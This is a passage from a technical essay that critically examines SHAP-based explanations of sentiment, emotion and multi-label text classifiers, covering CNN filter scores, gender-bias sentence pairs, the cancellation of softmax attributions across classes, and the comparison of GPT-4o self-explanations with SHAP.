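| Mixed | "a bedroom" | +0.296 | "in a bedroom with a small 32 tv" |
| Mixed | "complained" | +0.289 | "others have complained about" |
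| Mixed | "never disconnect" | −0.206 | "they will never disconnect me" |

"No problems", "horrible" and "easy" are unsurprising as signs of sentiment, but it is harder to see why a mention of a bedroom or the word "complained" should count in a product's favour.

### Where the odd scores come from

The size of the scores gives a clue. No player can change a probability by more than 1, so +1.192 must be on another scale, almost certainly log-odds. On that scale, "no problems" multiplied the odds of a positive label by about 3.3. The final layer only adds, so on the log-odds scale the filters do not interact, and the Shapley value of filter *j* is simply

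$$\phi_j=w_j\,(\theta_j-\bar\theta_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the filter's value in this review, $\bar\theta_j$ is its average over the reviews used for comparison, and $w_j$ is its weight in the final layer. The paper does not give this formula, but it follows from the network's design.

The formula means that a filter's score depends on how its best match in a review compares with that in an average review. Filter 86 scored +1.192 in the favourable review, where its best match was "no problems", and −0.206 in the mixed review, where it was "never disconnect". The filter's weight is the same in both, so one of these phrases must have matched it better than average and the other worse. Most likely the filter responds to phrases like "no problems" and scored negatively in the mixed review because nothing there matched closely. The chart then attaches the negative score to "never disconnect"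 because it was the closest match. Filter 120 also changes sign, from +0.268 for "but perhaps even" to −0.276 for "the bloody thing".

"A bedroom" and "complained" may have positive scores for the same reason. If a filter responds to negative phrases and finds only a weak match, the review's predicted sentiment becomes more positive, and CNN SHAP assigns that increase to the phrase that matched best. Context does not explain the score for "complained", because a one-word filter cannot detect that other people were complaining. "Rca" is a brand name, and the network may have learned that its buyers were satisfied. The printed scores are not enough to settle these cases without the filters' values, but they do show that a phrase's score in CNN SHAP can reflect something missing from the review.

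Zhao and colleagues also tested how many subsets Kernel SHAP needs. With ten inputs, 100 of the 1,024 subsets gave nearly the right values. But they tested a formula that only adds its inputs, which is the easiest case, whereas Yang and colleagues found unstable rankings for BERT classifiers, in which words interact.

### Merging overlapping phrases

Several filters often select the same words. In the fourth review, which praises a television, four filters selected "extremely pleased". Zhao and colleagues first add the scores of identical phrases, which gives "extremely pleased" a score of 1.482. They then merge it with the overlapping phrases "am extremely pleased" (1.236), "extremely pleased with" (0.871) and one with a smaller score. The result is "am extremely pleased with", which scores 3.749. Adding the scores preserves the total, and in their experiments it worked better than keeping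 only the highest score.

The merged phrases are easier to read than a list of near-duplicates, but the method joins any overlapping stretches the filters pick, even from separate remarks. The review has little punctuation, and two separate compliments became "beautiful colors easy set up", with a score of 1.637. Another merged phrase, "good the picture ease of", scored +0.183, although its "good" comes from "the speakers are not very good". A three-word filter can cover all of "not very good", but at least one filter picked a stretch that began with "good" and ran into the next remark. Using phrases therefore does not guarantee that the negator stays with the word it negates.

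### Why "no problems" and "the problem" fall on opposite sides

To describe the model over many reviews, Lundberg and Lee had suggested adding up the absolute scores. Zhao and colleagues objected that a phrase with one enormous score in one review could then outrank phrases that matter regularly. They replaced the scores with ranks. For each review they list the *k* phrases with the highest scores, and a phrase that reaches this list in *m* reviews, at ranks $r_1$ to $r_m$, gets

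$$\frac{1}{m+k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{k+1-r_i}{k}$$

With top-five lists, a phrase that came first three times and second twice scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/10 = 0.46. A phrase that came first in a single review scores only 1/6, because the extra *k* in the denominator lowers the scores of rare phrases. However, *m* excludes reviews in which the phrase occurred but did not make the list. A phrase that occurs in 1,000 reviews, comes first in 50 and misses the list in the rest scores 0.91, the same as one that occurs in only 50 and comes first in all of them.

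"Easy" has the highest score in the positive list (0.836), followed by "very pleased with" (0.740) and "no problems" (0.727). The negative list has "poor" (0.757), "waste" (0.754), "terrible" (0.733), "not worth" (0.710) and "the problem" (0.689). "No problems" and "the problem" can appear in opposite lists because each phrase has its own score. A chart of single words would combine the "problems" in "no problems" and "some problems", which both occur in the first review.

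This is an advantage over charts of single words, though a smaller one than it looks. Zhao and colleagues took the positive list from positive reviews and the negative list from negative ones, which makes a clean split more likely. The network has also learned "no problems" as a short fixed pattern, but in "I have not had a single problem", no three-word filter covers both "not" and "problem", so the network can only add up their separate effects. The positive list also includes "beat" by itself, probably from remarks such as "you can't beat the price", with the negator cut off.

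### Transformers on film reviews and tweets

Zhao and colleagues suggested explaining more complicated classifiers by training a CNN to imitate them, but left testing this to later work. Recent studies instead apply SHAP directly to transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT.

*From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) compared seven classifiers on IMDb film reviews, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on more text, labelled 93.0% correctly. A linear support vector machine, a much simpler model, reached 89.6%. It gives each of 10,000 words and short phrases a fixed weight and adds up the weights of those in the review. Its SHAP values come almost directly from these weights, as in the formula for the filters.

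The highlighted words are nearly the same for the linear model and the transformers. The linear model relied on "good", "better" and "excellent" for positive reviews, and on "boring", "bad" and "detrimental" for negative ones. For the transformers, Shanto and colleagues name "excellent", "captivating" and "boring". They do not say how many reviews they explained, and their SHAP chart shows two other models, one built from decision trees and the other an older kind of neural network.

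Models that differ in how they use context can thus produce similar word lists. Shanto and colleagues found that the older models were about 4 points more accurate with phrases of up to three words than with single words. That gain is slightly larger than RoBERTa's 3.4-point lead over the linear model, although the transformers read at most 128 tokens of each review, which may have lowered their accuracy. Error rates were also higher where single words mislead, at 16.8% for reviews with complicated negation and 18.9% for sarcastic ones, compared with 7.9% for ordinary reviews. Models often labelled "not without its advantage" as negative.

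Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025), in *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, tried to trace sentiment through BERT's layers. They hid whole phrases by replacing them with padding tokens, computed scores for the embedding layer (which gives each token its starting vector) and for the encoder layers above it, and added the two sets. They ran the method on all the sentences in two film-review datasets but discuss only three sentences, apparently chosen by hand.

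One review says that two actors "bring a fresh, quirky charm to the formula". The phrase "a fresh, quirky charm" had a negative score at the embedding layer and a positive one at the encoder layers. Thogesan and colleagues attribute the negative score to the critical context around the phrase. That cannot be right, because a token's vector at the embedding layer depends only on the token's identity and position, not on the surrounding words. The embedding layer also has no output for "positive" that SHAP could divide among the words, and the paper does not define one. Adding the scores of two layers therefore gives a total that does not correspond to any output of the classifier.

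They compared their method with ordinary token-level SHAP, which also gave strange results for this sentence. "Neither" and the surname "parker" counted as positive, and "bring" as negative. They judged their method better from their own reading of the charts and did not test it with other readers. Their third sentence was a sarcastic complaint about a late order, which BERT labelled positive. The phrases with "great" and "love" pushed the prediction towards positive, while "waiting an extra week" had a negative score. This explanation of the error is believable, but it covers only one sentence.

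*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) reports that Integrated Gradients explanations of DistilBERT on SST-2 repeatedly picked out adjectives, negations and intensifiers (words such as "very"). SHAP also picked out words related to sentiment, but its scores were noisier. The paper shows one example for each method and does not state how many sentences support the general description.

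*Integrating Explainability for Sentiment Interpretation, Misclassification, and Bias Detection* (2026), a preprint from Aston University, tests sentiment classifiers on more than 140,000 English tweets about women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). SHAP and Integrated Gradients linked both correct predictions and common errors to celebratory hashtags, negation and emotionally charged terms. The best classifier was accurate overall but tended to confuse neutral tweets with mildly positive ones.

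### Changing one word

A list of influential words in tweets about women in STEM cannot show whether the classifier treats women and men differently. "Women" could have a high average score because it often appears beside "proud" and "congratulations", and SHAP divides joint effects among the words that produce them. "Men" could also score just as high if it replaced "women" in the same tweet.

The Aston study used pairs of sentences that differ only in the gendered word, such as "Women in STEM" and "Men in STEM". The classifier gave the two versions systematically different sentiment scores, and the attributions differed too. Because only that word changed, it must have caused the difference in output. This conclusion doesn't depend on Shapley values, masking or a base value, since it comes from comparing the classifier's outputs on two complete sentences.

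SHAP can then show where the difference appears. Suppose a classifier gives "Women in STEM are brilliant" a 0.90 probability of being positive and "Men in STEM are brilliant" 0.84, and both sentences have a base value of 0.50. In this invented example, "women" gets +0.05 and "brilliant" +0.35 in the first sentence, while "men" gets +0.01 and "brilliant" +0.33 in the second. The other words get zero. The gap of 0.06 consists of 0.04 from the gendered word and 0.02 from "brilliant", which contributes slightly less in the sentence about men. SHAP's efficiency property guarantees that these parts add up to the whole gap, provided that the base values match.

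One weakness of this comparison, however, is that "Women in STEM", unlike "Men in STEM", is a familiar slogan and hashtag. A classifier may respond to the slogan and its celebratory associations rather than to gender in general. Testing pairs such as "female engineers" and "male engineers" would help to separate the two. The distinction matters for anyone who uses such classifiers to measure public opinion. Fouad and Alkooheji (2023), in *Sentiment analysis for women in STEM*, concluded from more than 250,000 tweets that attitudes were generally positive. If a classifier's score shifts whenever "women" appears, its results partly reflect its own bias.

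Earlier researchers had used the same design. Gupta, Vijay and Ramesh, in *Beyond the Binary*, applied SHAP and LIME to sentences that were identical apart from a feminine, neutral or masculine word. *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?* (2019) compared only the outputs of three models trained on SST-2. Two older kinds of model gave higher positive probabilities to sentences with female nouns, while BERT gave them to sentences with male nouns. In the training data, sentences with female nouns were more positive, averaging 0.599 against 0.535 for those with male nouns. The older models reproduced this pattern, but BERT reversed it, possibly because of its pre-training.

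Editing a sentence can test a highlighted negator in the same way. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020) describes a BERT classifier that correctly labelled all 56 sentences containing "not" in a standard set of film-review sentences. In one of them, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", a word-scoring method highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive, as "not the worst" should be. These edits are better evidence than the highlighting alone that this classifier combines "not" with the word it negates.

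Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to internal features of GPT-2, an early generative model, instead of to words. They edited SST-2 sentences and checked whether SHAP picked out the features that the edit had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a clause that expressed sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word.

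### What a sentiment word list would predict

Evaluative adjectives such as "excellent" and "horrible", negators, and intensifiers recur across these models and datasets. A reader could have predicted most of the adjectives from a sentiment word list alone, which labels words as positive or negative. People who like a product tend to call it excellent, so any classifier that predicts their ratings well will probably use the word. A chart with "excellent" and "boring" at the top is therefore reassuring, but it does little to distinguish one working sentiment classifier from another.

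Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, tested how much such a list can explain. They computed SHAP values for RoBERTa on 2,210 film-review sentences and compared them with the sentiment scores the dataset gives individual words. They used 300 of the sentences to write rules of the form "words of this kind have SHAP values in this range", and the rest to test the rules. Each range below is wide enough to make its rule correct for about 90% of the words it covers.

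| Kind of word | Range of SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive words | +0.01 to +1 |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to +1 |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to +0.05 |
| Stop words such as "the" and "of", on average | −0.07 to +0.12 |

For strong words, the list usually predicts the sign of the SHAP value but is almost no help in predicting its size. "Memorable" scored +0.48 in one sentence, and only 3.1% of the words rated more positive scored at least as high. For weaker words, even the sign is unreliable. Stop words make up nearly half of the text and should score close to zero, but more than a third fell outside the range from −0.05 to +0.05. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa leans towards "negative" when masking a stop word makes a sentence ungrammatical. If so, some of these scores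 result from the masking and do not reflect how the model processes complete sentences.

The exceptions are the most informative. In "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" had a SHAP value of −0.82, although its sentiment score in the dataset is close to neutral. A word list would not have flagged it, but a reader of film reviews would recognize it as strong criticism here.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the common practice of generalising from a few explanations. Most of the rules they drew from ten sentences held for fewer than 80% of the test-set words to which the rules applied, and rules drawn from a single sentence varied widely depending on the sentence chosen. This is a reason for caution about the general claims in papers that discuss three or five reviews.

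The comparison can also be tested by turning the SHAP values into a word list and measuring how well the list classifies text. Rizinski, Peshov and colleagues (2023) did this with RoBERTa in *Sentiment Analysis in Finance*. They computed SHAP values for the words in thousands of financial sentences, reduced each word to its dictionary form and averaged its scores. They assigned words that had pushed in both directions to the side with the larger total. Their program classifies a new sentence by adding up the values of its words, and it ran about 87 times as fast as RoBERTa.

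The new list averaged 72.7% accuracy on four sets of financial sentences, compared with 29.6% for a standard list compiled by experts. Most of this gap arose because the experts' list could not classify about 60% of the sentences, which Rizinski and colleagues counted as errors. On the sentences it could classify, it was slightly more accurate than the new list, at 76.6% to 74.4%. The test sets were also mostly positive. By their published counts, labelling every sentence positive would have averaged 77.5% in the same experiments, more than the new list's 72.7%. The new list was built from a transformer's SHAP values, but averaging them over contexts evidently lost much of what makes a transformer useful.

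Xie and Al-Moubayed found that a simple classifier based on sentiment words labelled 62.9% of the film-review sentences in SST-2 correctly, while one that used GPT-2's internal features reached 76.1%. Fine-tuned encoders do far better, and the larger BERT reached 94.9% in 2018. A word list can therefore predict many of the words that SHAP highlights but still miss much of the information that a classifier uses to label whole sentences correctly.

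## Emotion and multi-label classifiers: one explanation per class

A classifier that chooses between "positive" and "negative" needs only one set of SHAP values. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so a word that adds 0.3 to one takes 0.3 from the other, and the second explanation is the first with the signs reversed. An emotion classifier with six classes has a value function for each class, so every token gets six scores and a 20-token sentence gets 120. A word's SHAP value of 0.4 can't be interpreted without knowing which class it belongs to, and published charts sometimes leave that out.

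### Six explanations of one sentence

SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example*, a notebook in the software's documentation, applies the Partition explainer to a BERT model that sorts sentences into joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. The classifier gives one of the sentences, "i didnt feel humiliated", a 0.996 probability of sadness. The tokenizer splits "didnt" into two pieces, and the table adds their scores.

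| Class | Base value | "i" | "didnt" | "feel" | "humiliated" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.132 | +0.003 | +0.010 | −0.004 | +0.855 | 0.996 |
| Joy | 0.223 | −0.009 | +0.004 | +0.178 | −0.395 | 0.001 |
| Love | 0.107 | −0.008 | −0.021 | −0.001 | −0.076 | 0.001 |
| Anger | 0.279 | +0.015 | +0.036 | −0.130 | −0.199 | 0.001 |
| Fear | 0.088 | +0.001 | +0.014 | −0.022 | −0.080 | 0.001 |
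| Surprise | 0.172 | −0.003 | −0.044 | −0.021 | −0.105 | 0.000 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Along each row, the base value plus the word scores gives the output. Down each word's column, the scores cancel. (The third decimals are sometimes off by one or two because of rounding.)

"Humiliated" accounts for nearly all of the sadness, while "didnt" gets +0.010. That value is an average, which can be small even when a word has a large effect in the complete sentence, as "good" did in "not good film". Here, though, adding "didnt" to the rest of the sentence lowered the probability of sadness by at most 0.004, since it ends at 0.996 and cannot exceed 1. The classifier therefore responds to the denial of a feeling much as it would to the feeling itself.

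"Feel" gets +0.178 for joy even though the classifier gives the full sentence almost no probability of joy. This value most likely comes from the masked versions that hide "humiliated". Joy is the most common label in this dataset, so the classifier may predict it when given only "i ____ feel ____".

Another sentence in the notebook describes going "from feeling so hopeless to so damned hopeful" in the company of someone who cares. The classifier again returns sadness, with a probability of 0.995. "Hopeless" has a SHAP value of +0.599 for sadness. "Hopeful" has +0.250 for joy, the highest joy value of any word in the sentence, yet the probability of joy is only 0.001. Someone who looked only at the joy explanation would see "hopeful" strongly highlighted and could easily conclude that the classifier had detected the change from despair to hope.

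### Why a word's scores cancel

The zeros at the bottom of the table follow from softmax, which makes the class probabilities add up to 1 for every input, including every masked one. Write $v_k(S)$ for the probability of class *k* when only the tokens in *S* are visible, and $w(S)$ for the weight that the Shapley formula gives to *S*. Adding up token *i*'s scores over all classes gives

$$\sum_k \phi_i^{(k)}=\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl[\sum_k v_k(S\cup\{i\})-\sum_k v_k(S)\Bigr]=\sum_S w(S)\,[1-1]=0$$

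The axioms also imply that a token's scores across the six classes add up to zero. By additivity, their total is the token's score for the sum of the six probabilities. That sum is always 1, so no token changes it, and the dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a token that has no effect. The Partition explainer's tree-based scores also add up to zero, because the tree weights the masked texts in the same way for every class.

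A word that raises the probability of joy must lower that of at least one other class, so some of the blue shading in an emotion chart follows automatically from the red. How the negative scores are divided among the other classes depends heavily on the base values. With every word masked, this classifier gives anger 0.279 and fear 0.088. Both must end near zero once sadness reaches 0.996, so the words together lower anger by about 0.278 and fear by about 0.087. "Humiliated" accordingly gets −0.199 for anger and −0.080 for fear. This difference comes from the base values and doesn't show that the classifier treats humiliation as less compatible with anger than with fear. In log-odds, which the notebook also gives, the two scores are nearly equal, at −4.18 and −4.30.

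The log-odds scores do not sum to zero across the six classes. "Humiliated" gets +6.90 for sadness and a total of −25.07 for the other five. Logits, the raw scores before softmax, have no fixed sum either. A word could raise all six logits by 2 without changing any probability, and each of the six explanations would still show it as support. Only the differences between logits affect the prediction. By additivity, subtracting a word's anger score from its joy score gives its Shapley value for the gap between the two logits, which measures how far the word shifts the prediction towards joy over anger.

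Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, object to explaining each class probability separately. In their view, the information is in the ratios between the probabilities, which six separate explanations discard. They give each feature a distribution over the classes instead of one number per class. Applying a feature's distribution means multiplying it class by class with the current probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 1.

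Suppose the classifier starts from 0.5 for joy, 0.3 for sadness and 0.2 for anger, and a word's distribution is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying them class by class gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.04, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives about 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13. The word triples the ratio of sadness to each of the other two emotions and leaves the ratio of joy to anger at 2.5. But the probability of joy falls by 0.19 and that of anger by 0.08, which would look like a stronger effect on joy.

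Noé and colleagues prove that only this attribution satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency when multiplying and rescaling replace addition. For a softmax classifier with one masked text per subset, their attribution contains the same information as the logit scores after subtracting each token's average over the classes, so each token's scores again sum to zero over the classes. However, the attribution can't be shown by shading the words of a sentence. Three classes fit on a flat diagram with an arrow per feature, but six classes need five dimensions. Their examples include a standard dataset of flower measurements with only four features, while a 20-word sentence would need 20 arrows.

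### When several labels can apply

People often express more than one emotion at once. A multi-label classifier allows for this by passing each label's logit *z* through its own sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which gives a probability between 0 and 1 regardless of the other labels. The probabilities for eleven emotions can add up to any value between 0 and 11, so the derivation above no longer applies, and one word can raise the probabilities of both sadness and love without lowering any other label's.

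*Explainable Emotion Classification in Social Media* (Siddiqui, 2025) gives an example from the SemEval-2018 dataset of tweets, which has eleven emotion labels and allows several per tweet. In the tweet "I'm doing all this to make sure you smiling down on me bro", SHAP gave "smiling" the highest score for joy, optimism and love. In a six-way softmax classifier, a word with positive scores for three classes would need negative scores in the other three that cancel them out. Adding up each token's scores over all labels is a quick way to check which kind of output was explained. If every total is zero, the outputs were competing probabilities.

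If the explanations for joy, optimism and love are nearly identical, the classifier may not be telling the three apart. Annotators often assign related emotions together, so a classifier can score well by predicting them together. Subtracting one label's scores from another's helps here too. If "smiling" had +0.50 for joy and +0.45 for love, it would raise joy by only 0.05 more than love, and the words that better distinguish the two might be much further down both lists.

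A multi-label classifier returns a set of labels, usually those whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. SHAP normally explains the probabilities, not the thresholding. If a tweet gets 0.52 for sadness and 0.48 for love, the two explanations can look alike even though the classifier returns only sadness. Sadness is 0.02 above the threshold, so if the words don't interact, removing any word that contributes more than 0.02 would drop the label. A word near the bottom of the chart can therefore be as decisive as the one at the top.

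Explaining each returned label also does not explain the set of labels as a whole. The example below uses invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.5 for a tweet that says only "finally home".

| Visible text | Joy | Sadness | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | none |
| "finally" | 0.10 | 0.20 | none |
| "home" | 0.80 | 0.55 | joy, sadness |
| "finally home" | 0.80 | 0.20 | joy |

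The classifier returns joy, and in the explanation of joy "home" gets +0.70 and "finally" gets 0. But deleting "finally" would change the result to joy and sadness. The word's influence appears only in the explanation of sadness, where it gets −0.175, and few people would open the chart for a label the classifier did not return. Defining *v*(*S*) as 1 when the classifier returns exactly {joy} and 0 otherwise explains the set directly, and gives the two words 0.5 each. However, this value function ignores near misses and has to be redefined for every set of labels.

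Some multi-label systems use a classifier chain, where the outputs of earlier classifiers become inputs of later ones. *Interpretation of multi-label classification models using shapley values* (Chen, 2021) compares this design with separate classifiers for each label. Suppose "smiling" makes the first classifier in a chain return joy, and the second gives love a probability of 0.70 after joy and 0.10 otherwise. The correct Shapley values for love then depend on which inputs count as players. If only the words do, "smiling" gets +0.60. If the joy label does too, the label gets the whole +0.60 and "smiling" gets 0.

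Chen's data are tables, not text, but they show that a chart combining labels can hide differences between them. In a food-truck survey with twelve labels, average income was the most important input overall, but it mattered a great deal for "snacks" and little for "Chinese food".

A classifier's accuracy on this task depends on the measure. The usual one, the Jaccard index, takes the number of labels that appear in both the correct and predicted sets and divides it by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the correct labels are joy, optimism and love and the classifier returns the first two, it scores 2/3, but it would score 0 on exact match, which requires the whole set to be right. Siddiqui reports a Jaccard accuracy of 62.4% on SemEval-2018 for a version of RoBERTa. The thesis's best model, a GPT-4o tuned on human preferences, reached 68.6% but returned exactly the right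 set for only 47.5% of tweets.

### What the emotion studies highlighted

Studies that report SHAP words for emotion classifiers mostly find words that name or plainly express an emotion. The strength of this finding depends on how many texts each word's result is based on, and that number is often very small.

In *Explainable Transformer Models for Human Emotion Recognition*, Azhar, Riaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on a collection of 20,000 short English sentences with the same six emotions as SHAP's notebook. The model labelled 92.4% of the test sentences correctly. Its F1 score was highest for sadness (0.96) and joy (0.95), and lowest for love (0.82) and surprise (0.79). Azhar and colleagues attribute the low score for love to its overlap with joy, and the low score for surprise to a lack of training examples. The paper lists only 16 test sentences for surprise, which must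 be a mistake, because no whole number out of 16 gives the reported recall of 0.80. The listed classes also add up to 1,950 sentences instead of 2,000. If the missing 50 belong to surprise, that class has 66 sentences, and 53 correct would give a recall of 0.80.

They then applied four explanation methods to the same classifier.

| Method | Texts explained | Words it ranked highly |
|---|---|---|
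| SHAP | 100 | "cold", "outraged", "fearful", "hated", "really", "irritated" |
| LIME | One per emotion | "anger" and "end" (anger); "optimistic", "feeling" and "arrived" (joy); "stunned" (surprise) |
| Integrated Gradients | One per emotion | "anger" (anger); "uncomfortable" and "shop" (fear); "arrived", "deft" and "slender" (joy) |
| Attention in the last layer | One | "rotten", "feeling", "rather" |

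Azhar and colleagues conclude that the methods agree and that the classifier has learned genuine emotional meaning, but the table only weakly supports this. The methods mostly explained different sentences, so the table hardly tests whether they agree, and "shop", "end" and "slender" are not emotional words. The paper also reports that LIME's rankings often differed substantially from SHAP's.

The SHAP ranking puts "cold" first, with a mean absolute score of 0.84, but a single sentence may account for that position. The sentences average 19 words, so a word like "cold" probably occurs only once or twice in a sample of 100. The formula for the average also has no index for the class, so a reader cannot tell which emotion "cold" affected.

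The most relevant study for comparing models is by Najm and colleagues. They used GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments with 27 emotion categories, and kept six: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.825, DistilBERT 0.816 and BERT 0.806. The three models agreed completely on joy and less on sadness and fear. The words SHAP highlighted overlapped across models but also differed, which Najm and colleagues take as a possible sign of deeper semantic and cultural complexity in emotional language. The differences could also have simpler causes. RoBERTa and BERT split words differently, so SHAP divides the output among different tokens, and each model has its own base values. Explaining several retrained copies of one model would show how much the explanations differ without any difference in architecture.

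*EmTract* (2021) handled its averages more carefully. It explains a DistilBERT model that sorts messages from StockTwits, a social network for investors, into six emotions and neutral. For each class, the study averaged each word's scores across 10,000 hand-labelled messages and listed the top 15 words. The averages keep their signs, so a high value means that the word tends to raise the model's score for that class. The study excluded words that appeared only once, but a minimum of two is still low for a general claim about a word.

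Separate charts for each class also make strange words easier to notice. *Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts* (2025) reports "insulting" and "furious" as strong evidence for anger. "Wonderful" and "thank" raised the score for joy, while "horrible" and "racism" lowered it. For surprise, the top word was "gt", followed by "reality", "something" and "accidental". "Gt" is left over from "&amp;gt;", the HTML code for ">", and probably entered the dataset during collection.

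The study advises readers to disregard "gt" as spurious, but it seems to be the most informative entry on the chart. "gt" can hardly mean surprise, yet the chart suggests that the classifier uses it to predict surprise. Forum users often put ">" ("gt" in HTML) before a passage they are quoting, and replies that quote someone may express surprise more often than other comments. Deleting "gt" from those texts and running the classifier again would show whether its predictions depend on it.

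*Interpreting BERT Using LIME and SHAP* (Shukla, 2025) uses both methods to explain a multi-label BERT that predicts film genres from plot summaries, so it adds little on emotion. It provides synthetic visualisations as a guide for practitioners. It describes LIME's explanations as intuitive and specific to each case, and SHAP's as more consistent across the dataset.

### A "BERT score" for explanations

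In *Towards Interpretable Emotion Classification*, Fahim Siddiqui, Inkpen and Gelbukh (2024) tried to measure which explanations are best. On SemEval-2018, they compared SHAP and LIME explanations of RoBERTa with explanations GPT-4 wrote for its own labels. They reported a "BERT score" of 59.66% for the generated text, 54.17% for SHAP and 53.22% for LIME, and concluded that generative AI explains better.

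The name BERTScore is misleading here because it normally refers to an established measure of similarity between two texts, computed by matching the vectors BERT gives to their tokens. That would require reference explanations, and the study had none. Siddiqui's thesis, which repeats the figures and names the model as GPT-4o, describes a different procedure, usually called sufficiency. Siddiqui trained a new BERT classifier on the explanation texts alone, without the tweets, and measured how accurately it recovered the emotion labels. The 54% for SHAP is therefore the accuracy of a classifier given only the words SHAP selected.

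Siddiqui turned SHAP's scores into a text by joining the words that scored above 0.4 into a string. This discards a lot of information. If three words each contribute 0.3 to a label, the string includes none of them. The rule would reduce the three sentences in SHAP's notebook to "humiliated", "hopeless" and "greedy" if it were applied to their probability scores. The string also leaves out each word's score and the label it belongs to. Siddiqui acknowledges that another threshold might change the result.

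GPT-4o, by contrast, writes whole sentences that include the answer. Its explanation of the "smiling" tweet lists anticipation, joy, optimism, sadness and trust by name. A second classifier can recover the labels by spotting these names, so the score could be just as high if GPT-4o had picked its labels at random and made up a justification for each. The two methods also explain different models: SHAP's words explain RoBERTa's predictions, and the generated texts explain GPT-4o's. The 5.5-point lead is therefore almost no evidence of which explanation better reflects what determined a label.

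Real BERTScore would not have measured faithfulness, which requires changing the input or the model and observing the output. If GPT-4o's text closely resembled reference explanations written by people and SHAP's word list did not, the result would show that GPT-4o writes the way people do, which is a form of plausibility. The calculation compares two texts and does not involve the classifier, so the same explanation would get the same score even if the classifier were replaced with one that reaches the same label by a different route.

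Siddiqui later tuned GPT-4o on explanations that people had compared and rated, and the model's sufficiency score rose to 63.66%. The tuned model may well give better explanations, and human raters preferred them. But tuning a model to write clear explanations that match the labels is also likely to make those labels easier to recover from the text.

### Emotions that no word names

The writer of the "smiling" tweet is addressing someone who has almost certainly died. GPT-4o's text includes this point: "Sadness is implied by the fact that you are not present." "Smiling" had the highest SHAP score for joy, optimism and love, which reasonably explains why RoBERTa would predict those emotions. The grief comes from the whole phrase "smiling down on me", since none of its words is sad on its own.

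*Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion* (Singh, Caragea and Li, 2023) tested this more systematically. A trigger is the part of a text that describes what provoked the emotion, such as a diagnosis or a flooded house. Three linguistics students marked the triggers in 900 posts about hurricanes, cancer and general topics, with close agreement (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). Singh and colleagues then computed SHAP values for EmoBERTa, an emotion classifier of the BERT family. They compared the highlighted words with the triggers, with each post's topical keyphrases (extracted by a separate program), and with a standard list of emotion words.

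| Posts | Classifier's macro F1 | Overlap of SHAP words with triggers (F1) | Correlation with keyphrases | Correlation with emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| Cancer | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| General (GoEmotions) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The words SHAP highlighted rarely matched the triggers. The scores followed the keyphrases most closely, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate certain topics with certain emotions. In a collection of hurricane tweets, for example, a classifier may predict fear from a word like "evacuation" without identifying what happened to the writer. The emotion-word list overlapped even less with the triggers (an F1 of 0.05 to 0.08), so the word that names a feeling is usually in a different part of the text from what provokes it.

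The low overlap has other possible causes. EmoBERTa was often wrong, and there is no reason to expect the explanation of a wrong prediction to match the trigger of the right emotion. Singh and colleagues also set high cutoffs: a word needed a SHAP value of 0.85 to count towards an exact match and 0.60 towards a partial one. If these are probabilities, "hopeless" in the notebook's example, at 0.599, would have missed even the lower cutoff. GPT-4 matched the triggers far better, with an F1 of 0.65 to 0.68, but it was asked to name the important words. Its score shows that it can find triggers, but not whether it used them to choose the emotion.

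Sarcasm causes a related problem, because the emotional word is present but suggests the wrong emotion. If a six-class classifier takes "love" literally in "I just love being ignored", the word might get a SHAP value of +0.60 for the love class. Its values for the other five classes must then sum to −0.60, and much of that may fall on anger, the correct class. The chart would show the error accurately but still look sensible to anyone who had not read the sentence. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a library for explaining transformers, describes a scenario where a developer has the same difficulty with an emotion model, because the highlighted tokens look plausible but several predictions are wrong.

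One way to help a classifier with implied emotions is to state them in the input. *Lotus at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an entry in a competition on multi-label emotion detection, notes that transformers have difficulty with short sentences that explain little. The team used Llama 3, a generative model, to write an explanation of each sentence, then trained RoBERTa on the sentence and explanation together. SHAP would then divide the credit for a label among the words of both. The explanation would probably contain words such as "grief" or "relief", which could receive most of the credit even though the person whose emotion the classifier is meant to detect didn't write them.

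## Fake-news and news-bias classifiers: wording versus truth

The evidence for a sentiment or emotion label is mostly in the text, since words like "horrible" and "furious" are part of what those labels are about, but checking whether a news report is true usually requires other sources. For example, "The council approved the budget on Tuesday" reads the same whether or not the council did so, and a classifier that receives only the text cannot check the council's minutes. It may have picked up some general knowledge in pre-training, but from labelled examples it mostly learns how the genuine and fake texts in one dataset differ in wording, topic and source. If those differences are large, it can score close to 100% without checking any facts.

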